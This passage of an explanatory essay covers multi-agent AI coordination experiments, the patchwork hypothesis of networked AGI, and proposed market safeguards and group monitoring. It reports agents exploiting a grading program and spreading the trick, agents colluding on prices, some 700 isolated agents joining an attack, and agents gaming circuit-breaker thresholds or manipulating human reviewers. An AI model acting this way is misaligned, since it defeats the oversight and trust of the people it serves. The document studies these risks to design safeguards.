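- **Merge queue:** four programmers want their changes tested and merged before a release, but there isn't time for all of them.
- **Clinic:** urgent patients need appointments on a full calendar, so each booking means moving a routine patient and finding that person another time.
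- **Group orders:** friends or colleagues share a food order or a trip, and one of them has a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

The coordinator did better in all four. For the first two settings, the table shows the value of the completed work as a share of the maximum possible value. For the clinic, it shows the share of cases in which the urgent patient was booked on time and the displaced patient was rebooked.

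| Setting | Model | Coordinator | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

On group orders, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did, even though the teams used more tokens. One pass through 74 of the scenarios with teams of Opus 5 processed about 3.4 billion tokens, more than all the other arrangements combined.

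The causes and remedies differed between settings. In the computing budget setting, many agents never acted. As teams grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. No agent seemed to take responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Adding a lead agent helped at every team size, even when it could only give advice. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but the largest teams still did not.

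The merge queue also needed clear priorities. Teams reached 97 percent when all the agents had the release manager's order of importance and a lead announced which change to drop. Opus 5 agents given the same order of importance did about as well without a lead.

In the clinic, agents often had the facts but didn't act on them. Opus 5's agents tended to book urgent patients on a later day to avoid moving anyone. New instructions told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and book the appointment before the call ended. Success rose to 95 percent for Opus 5 and 92 percent for Sonnet 5. Both did better than the coordinator, but it had worked without these instructions, which might have improved its results too.

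Messaging did not help Opus 5 agents in the clinic. They succeeded in 81 percent of cases when they could share information only through the patients' notes and the calendar, and in 70 percent when they could also message each other, so the shared workspace seems to have been enough there.

With group orders, the message usually reached the agent too late. In 94 to 99 percent of completed orders, somebody had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the request was in that agent's context window only 47 to 67 percent of the time. The best remedy was changing the software to block checkout until the agent had read its messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had failed with Opus 5, 73 percent honoured the request with this change, compared with 46 percent in a plain rerun and 47 percent when only a lead could place the order. A lead can supply missing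 priorities, but it can overlook an unread message as easily as any other agent.

The simplest remedy is to have one agent serve everyone, though this is often unrealistic. A clinic's patients might accept it, but two companies negotiating a contract would be unlikely to give all their instructions to the same agent.

### Outside the laboratory

The experiments show that these failures can happen, but not how often they will. Anthropic deliberately created the conflict between the three programmers, though it says that behaviour in real use inspired the design. The 98 percent figure is therefore the rate of truces once such a conflict exists, and nobody knows how common such conflicts are. The 2.4 million requests came from a single run. The hidden profile tasks are also chosen to be misleading, whereas in most real decisions the shared facts probably support the right choice.

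All the agents in Anthropic's experiments were Claude models. *Worse Together* found similar problems with models from OpenAI and Alibaba, so the failures are not limited to one company's models. However, its users were simulated, and every scenario involved a shortage. Software scored the outcomes from the logs, which makes the main results fairly solid. It is less certain that more than half of the Claude teams' group orders contained an invented claim about somebody, because a Claude model identified the claims and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

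### Why tests of single models miss these failures

Developers mostly test one agent at a time. On Anthropic's hidden profile tasks, every model scored close to 100 percent alone, so individual tests would not have distinguished Mythos 5, whose groups were right 85 percent of the time, from a model whose groups were right 17 percent of the time. Li and colleagues likewise found that neither a model's size nor its individual accuracy reliably predicted how well its groups did.

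Other failures appear only with several agents. A single agent that asks for a place in a queue 30 times a second will get its job done, and a single seller has nobody to collude with. Teams also differ from single agents in a much broader quality, how ethically they behave. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), teams found solutions across 12 tasks that were more effective but less ethical than a single agent's, although developers had trained the models individually to behave ethically. The tasks were fairly ordinary business work for a consultancy or a software company.

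*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends testing the whole system, with all its agents and tools, in a controlled environment that resembles its real use. The test has to run for many rounds, because some failures take time to develop. The price agreement, for example, was not complete until round three.

Even a test of the whole system may cover only one arrangement of it. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) found that changing only the order in which agents acted could move the approval rate by 59 percentage points with a small Llama model. The claim in the paper's full title that safety does not depend on the model's scale or alignment goes too far, because Anthropic's models behaved very differently in identical arrangements. Tests still need to vary the order, but ten agents can act in more than 3.6 million orders,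 so testers can try only a sample.

By August 2026, little of this testing had reached the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Anderson found only two examples: a set of basic tests of group abilities for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Cost is part of the difficulty. According to Paliskara and colleagues, running all their arrangements once, one after another, takes about 370 hours, and most researchers can't yet afford such experiments.

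## The patchwork hypothesis: general intelligence from a network of agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general machine intelligence may first appear in an unplanned network in which agents from thousands of companies hire one another. According to their **patchwork hypothesis**, no single agent has to be general, because agents with different skills trade services and eventually the network as a whole can do whatever people can do. Nobody can test such a network as a whole before its release, as a developer can with a team of agents it owns.

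The idea owes much to Drexler's services, but Drexler described a system that people could choose to build. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about a patchwork that forms spontaneously, because developers who build one on purpose can add safeguards as they go.

### Why a network might come first

One reason is that the best model is too expensive for most jobs, so companies often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Suppose a job costs $1 with the best model and 5 cents with a small specialist, which can handle 90 percent of such jobs. A company that sends only the remaining 10 percent to the best model pays 14.5 cents per job on average. Even if the best model's price fell by half, this mixture would still be much cheaper than using the best model for every job. Tomašev and colleagues expect savings like these to support countless specialised agents, along with software that sends each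 job to a suitable one.

Specialisation can come from the harness as well as the model. A harness for tax work contains rules and checks from tax law, which help with tax returns and may get in the way elsewhere. Two agents running on the same model can therefore have different skills.

The agents also need a way to find and use each other. In 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to data sources, and Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents. Tomašev and colleagues think such protocols may matter as much as the agents' own skills.

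The financial report from the first section could be produced in a market, where nobody has to design the combination of agents in advance. The orchestrator might belong to an investment firm and the three other agents to three other companies. The orchestrator looks up a document-reading agent in a directory, pays it for the figures from a company's filings, and passes them to an agent that runs code. If the filings are in Japanese and no agent in the directory can read them, the orchestrator hires a translator first.

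The network would grow slowly if each new connection took months of engineering, much as factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. If standards made connections almost effortless, it could grow faster than anyone could build safeguards. A better orchestrator could also make the network suddenly more capable by making good use of skills its agents already had.

People might not notice when a patchwork became generally intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Overseers could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, and watch for stable groups that exchange unusually large amounts of information. But to confirm that no member could solve a task alone, they would have to know what the best member could do with the same tools and budget.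 Researchers have often failed to measure this even for teams of three or four agents.

A patchwork could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human help might make the idea trivial, since a network with people in it can do what people do. They would still count such a network as generally intelligent, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and people did only narrow jobs, such as inspecting a site.

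### Intelligence as a social product

Evans and colleagues place networks of agents in a longer history of "intelligence explosions", each of which, they argue, produced a new social unit of thought rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's working life. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what role the accounts played in the wider economy, and in this sense the system was more intelligent than he was.

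On this view, language models continue the sequence because they learned from the written record of that social activity. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) extend the history back to the origin of multicellular life and conclude that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more than any one model. They write that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", which Neely (2026) explains in *Agent networks* as meaning that an agent is a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools.

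Some of the historical examples fit the thesis badly. One is that primate intelligence increased with group size, not with the difficulty of the habitat. This example draws on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's hypothesis, which links larger groups to larger brains. Social life may have driven that change, but the change was an improvement in individual brains.

A more serious problem is that people had no alternative to organisation. Nobody could double the size of a scribe's brain, copy it or let it read the whole archive at once. AI developers can pay to do all of these things to a model. We can therefore infer little about which route is cheaper for machines from the fact that human intelligence grew mainly through institutions. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can exchange information much faster than people, and that an orchestrator can communicate with every member directly,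 without layers of managers. These differences favour networks, but they also weaken the analogy with human institutions.

An animal's cells share an interest in the survival of the whole, a condition that networks of agents mostly don't meet. Nearly all the cells carry the same genes and depend on the same few cells to pass them on, so a cell that multiplies at the body's expense usually gains nothing in the long run. Copies of one model also share their parameters, but they may work for rival companies. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a working group that considered another biological model, symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms combine into a new form of life. The mitochondria in human cells descend from free-living bacteria, but they have lost most of their ancestors' genes and can no longer survive outside a cell. Companies whose agents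 trade with each other keep far more independence.

Human societies also fail, often because everyone makes the same mistake. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a friendly but sceptical blog post about an essay in *Science* by Evans and others, treats the idea that agents will form a collective superintelligence as an AI industry narrative. Large numbers of agents are not evidence of collective superintelligence. Antikythera's *The Silicon Interior* drew the social lesson from Moltbook, a social network on which 1.5 million agents outnumbered human observers by nearly a hundred to one. To show that Moltbook passes the patchwork test, one would have to name tasks that it routinely solves and that its members cannot solve alone.

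The practical half of the thesis does not depend on the history. Models are usually trained by having people rate their answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", which relies on roles and rules more than on each agent's character. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills the roles. In one of their examples, a labour department's AI checks a company's hiring software for unequal effects on different groups. In another, a court's AI examines whether the government's risk assessments are constitutional.

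Courts, however, rely on more than roles. A judge who takes bribes can lose a career and go to prison, and a losing party can appeal to different judges. An agent has no career to lose, and an appeal might go to another copy of the same model. Institutions for agents may resemble human ones, but they will need a different source of enforcement, most likely the people and companies behind the agents.

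### More speed, or more ability?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that very large numbers of agents will add much intelligence. He argues that more agents are useful mainly for speed. They can finish many problems sooner, but their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. Naam is responding to the prediction that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves into superintelligence by doing AI research in parallel.

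According to Naam, token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held throughout, each doubling of tokens would bring about 7 percent more experiments. He also tentatively estimates that the feedback from better AI to better AI software is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

The OpenAI figure is striking, but it is indirect evidence about groups of agents. It counts tokens rather than agents, and a shortage of chips could have limited the experiments no matter how many agents were available to plan them. It also measures the number of experiments but not their quality, so a researcher who used the extra tokens to design one excellent experiment instead of ten poor ones would look unproductive.

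A simple calculation gives the argument more support. Suppose one copy of a model has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem. If 100 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each copy of an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of proving a theorem, the chance that at least one of 100 copies succeeds is about 0.01 percent. Using ten times as many agents compensates only for a tenfold drop in each agent's chance of success. Copies that make correlated errors would do worse still.

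Naam plots such gains on charts where one unit is the improvement from one agent to ten. The rule in the last paragraph gives two units for 100 agents and nine for a billion. A more optimistic model, in which ability grows with the square root of the number of agents, gives about four units for 100 agents and 14,600 for a billion. The two models give fairly similar results at the scale of most experiments but very different ones at a billion agents, so the conclusion about a billion depends almost entirely on which curve one extends.

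Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like and that the diminishing returns may change. His conclusion would have to change if agents became much better at dividing problems among themselves, although he suspects that the structure of machine-learning problems may prevent this. He also lists measurements to track and makes predictions about newly released Anthropic data, which he treats as a natural experiment.

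Defenders of the patchwork hypothesis have a good answer, which is that their claim is about breadth. A network becomes general by adding an accountant's skills to a radiologist's and a lawyer's, even if it never solves a problem too hard for its best member. Naam asks whether a million copies of today's models could solve the hardest problems in AI research, so his argument could be entirely right about superintelligence without refuting this claim.

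They can also argue that the returns depend on how the agents work together. ScaleMAS got more out of the same four agents when they could read each other's notes. Mollick (2026) writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had expected organising agents to take careful human design, like building a company, but now thinks AI can learn to do it. If so, the curves researchers have measured may reflect badly managed groups. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) similarly argue that AI's economic effects depend on thresholds in coordination as well as on the skill of individual systems. An economy might change little while agents gain skills separately, then quickly once they can work together.

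Noah Smith, the blogger who first published the essay, replied differently in his introduction. He wasn't sure how much the limits of groups matter while the underlying models keep improving so steadily. That is a reasonable answer to Naam's doubts about AI progress, but it is awkward for the patchwork hypothesis because it suggests that one model might become general before any network needs to.

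### Has one model become the whole patchwork?

When Tomašev and colleagues set out the hypothesis, they wrote that no individual model or agent was close to having all the abilities AGI requires, and that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the model behind OpenAI's October manuscripts produced results on hundreds of open mathematical problems.

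The financial report example is also out of date. In December 2025 it illustrated an ability that the group of four agents had but no single agent did. A current model with a search tool, a document reader and a place to run code could do all four agents' work. The agents' skills differed mainly because each had been given different tools.

Mollick describes a music video made from one prompt. Claude Fable wrote the lyrics and submitted them to Suno, a service that generates songs, and Claude Opus 5.5 did everything else by writing code. A specialist system still made the music, but an image generator, which would recently have seemed essential, was unnecessary. Each new general model can replace some of the specialists in a patchwork like this, and it is hard to name many mental skills that will stay out of general models' reach for long.

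Models still have gaps in their abilities, and Tomašev and colleagues are right that a model can reason very well about a hard problem and then make a basic mistake on an easy one. But a network can make up for a weakness only if at least one of its agents doesn't have it, and specialised agents built on the same model may all have it.

Differences in access will probably last longer than differences in skill. A hospital's agent can read patients' records, a bank's agent can move money, and a port's agent can assign a ship to a berth. Institutions grant these powers and have good reasons to divide them, so a model doesn't gain them by becoming more capable. A network could therefore do things that no member could do alone, even if every member ran on the same general model. This keeps much of the hypothesis, but as a claim about what the network has the power to do rather than how intelligent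 it is.

The argument from cost also holds, since companies will still use small models for simple jobs. But it explains why networks of specialists will exist, not why general capability should appear in them first. On present evidence, a single model with a good harness seems more likely than a spontaneous network to develop general capability first. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) also treats better coordination between agents as a way to get beyond AGI. This gives groups their main role after AGI, whereas under the patchwork hypothesis they produce it in the first place.

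Tomašev and colleagues say that their safeguards would be useful either way, including in a world with several AGIs that trade with each other. If access is what a network adds, the case for controlling that access may be even stronger.

### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose a defence with four layers. Rules built into the market shape what agents can do and gain, and every agent must meet minimum safety standards before entering the market. People and software monitor it while it runs, and laws, insurance and international agreements apply from outside. They don't expect any one measure to be enough, so the defence depends on the layers not all failing for the same reason.

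**Market design** uses prices to discourage agents from harming others. If some agents fill a shared database with near-copies of existing entries, every search becomes slower and less accurate. The market could charge more for entries that closely resemble earlier ones, so that an agent pays a high fee for text that is 95 percent redundant and very little for something new. A tiny fee per request could similarly discourage agents from flooding a service. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents made 2.4 million requests in one run. At a hundredth of a cent each, these would have cost $240, while 100 requests would have cost one cent.

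Prices could also work against safety, because customers may prefer a careless agent if careful checks make the alternatives slower and more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues propose that certified agents command a higher price, but they admit that costs and risks are often hard to estimate in advance. Their proposal also works only if buyers can trust the certificate.

When prices work too slowly, circuit breakers would act, as they do on stock exchanges. A sudden rise in transactions might first raise fees for the agents involved, then limit how often they can act, and finally pause all non-essential activity until someone investigates. Capable agents could learn to stay just below a known limit, so some triggers would have to be secret.

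**Identity** ties each agent to someone who can be sued. An agent would sign its actions with a cryptographic key that nobody can forge, and a central directory would link the key to the agent's legal owner. Any agents it created would be linked to the same owner. In the financial example, the investment firm could find out which company's agent had supplied a false profit figure, even if the figure had passed through five more agents.

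**Reputation** lets agents use records of past conduct to choose partners. The system has to resist an owner who creates a thousand fake agents to praise a real one. When an agent breaks the rules, the system has to quickly suspend its key and freeze its assets. If one agent cheats and 10,000 others run on the same model with the same harness, its conduct is evidence about all of them. Separate scores for each agent would leave out this evidence, but suspending them all could stop much of the market.

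Agents with demanding jobs would also deposit a **stake**, which they would lose if an independent overseer found that they had been malicious or negligent. If cheating brings a gain G and the chance of detection is q, the stake S makes cheating unprofitable when

q × S > (1 − q) × G

With a gain of $2,000 and a 10 percent chance of detection, the stake must exceed $18,000. With a 50 percent chance, $2,000 is enough. Stakes therefore depend on good detection and on an owner who cares about the money and can change the agent's behaviour. Stakes would do little about an agent that misleads its customers because of a training fault.

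**Limits on connection** are meant to contain whatever the other rules miss. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies markets of agents by whether they were designed or arose spontaneously, and by how open they are to the ordinary economy. The default is a spontaneous, open market. A designed, sealed market would be safe for experiments but would produce nothing anyone could use. Tomašev and colleagues favour a market with a few guarded openings, where agents get outside data only through approved channels and a person approves important actions before they take effect.

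Inside the market, barriers would separate groups of agents with different powers. An agent that runs code could contact one that reads private data only through a slow gateway that keeps a record. This would slightly delay the investment firm's report, but an agent trying to copy the clients' files would have to send its request through the gateway, where it would be monitored.

Human approval is the weakest part of this. Someone who needs two minutes for each decision can make 240 in an eight-hour day. A market with a million important actions a day would need more than 4,000 full-time reviewers, who would soon approve most requests out of habit. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check them, so other AI systems would do most of the checking.

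An experiment at Google DeepMind gives some idea of how agents behave when other agents break a rule. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 100 agents were given 71 mathematical conjectures and told not to cheat. One found a way to exploit the grading program, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. Fourteen percent of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported it. Encouragingly, more agents reported the cheating than took part, but at least 60 of the 100 did neither. A committee that read its reports once a day would have been far too late to stop the trick from spreading.

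### Who is responsible for what a group does?

In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with each other, and about 700 of them joined an attack. Removing any one of the 700 would probably have made no difference. If an agent is responsible only when removing it would have prevented the harm, then none of them would be responsible.

Corporate law has long dealt with a similar problem. When a company causes harm through the small decisions of hundreds of employees, a court can hold the company liable without working out each person's share. Tomašev and colleagues take this as a sign that the law can handle groups of agents too. The comparison fits a case in which all the agents belong to one developer. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, would go further and make one named executive responsible for the whole arrangement of models, tools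 and permissions, not just the model.

In their institutional view, Evans and colleagues write that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role, as with judges and juries. Neely agrees about the quality of the work but corrects this view on accountability. Anyone may fill a role, but a particular person has to answer for the system that created the role. A courtroom meets both conditions, since the judge's role is standard but each judgment carries the name of the judge who made it.

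A spontaneous network is much harder to fit into corporate law, because it has no directors, bank account or agreed list of members. If agents from 40 companies together caused a loss of $10 million, making every owner liable for the full amount would compensate the victim. But it would also punish a company whose agent only translated one document, and careful companies might leave the market. Dividing the loss by contribution would be fairer, but it would require measuring each contribution, which Tomašev and colleagues call a hard problem even for a single agent's actions. An insurance fund that all owners pay into could compensate the victim while the companies argued over their shares. Riskier agents would carry higher premiums, which would have to be high enough to discourage recklessness.

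Monitoring also has to cover the group, because agents whose individual transcripts look harmless can together carry out a harmful project. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to map which agents communicate with each other, how much, and which groups are becoming more capable or gathering resources. Among 1,200 agents there are 719,400 possible pairs, too many for people to examine one by one, but software can search the map for unusual clusters. Stopping a group requires a similar map of delegated work, since shutting down one agent may leave the agents it delegated work to still running.

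Such a map shows only the channels that somebody is watching. Agents that should be isolated need separate monitoring for any contact between them. Anthropic's experiments found that copies of one model often make the same choice without any contact, so an alarm based only on similar actions at the same moment would go off constantly. Overseers would do better to look for information that an agent could have obtained only from another agent.

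Whoever runs the directory, the monitors and the circuit breakers has great power. A company that controlled them could suspend its competitors' agents, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful group of agents might also capture these controls. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), Naam prefers a world in which almost everyone has access to capable AI. He relies on its many owners to check one another, and accepts that there will be accidents and malicious use. This view doesn't require groups of agents to become much more intelligent, because the benefit he expects is a wide distribution of power. But in a market with no central authority, nobody could suspend a key or stop an attack by 700 agents. Several independent bodies could share that authority, each able to pause part of the market briefly and required to explain itself to the others, though they would have to act within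 minutes if bad conduct spread as fast as it did in DeepMind's experiment.
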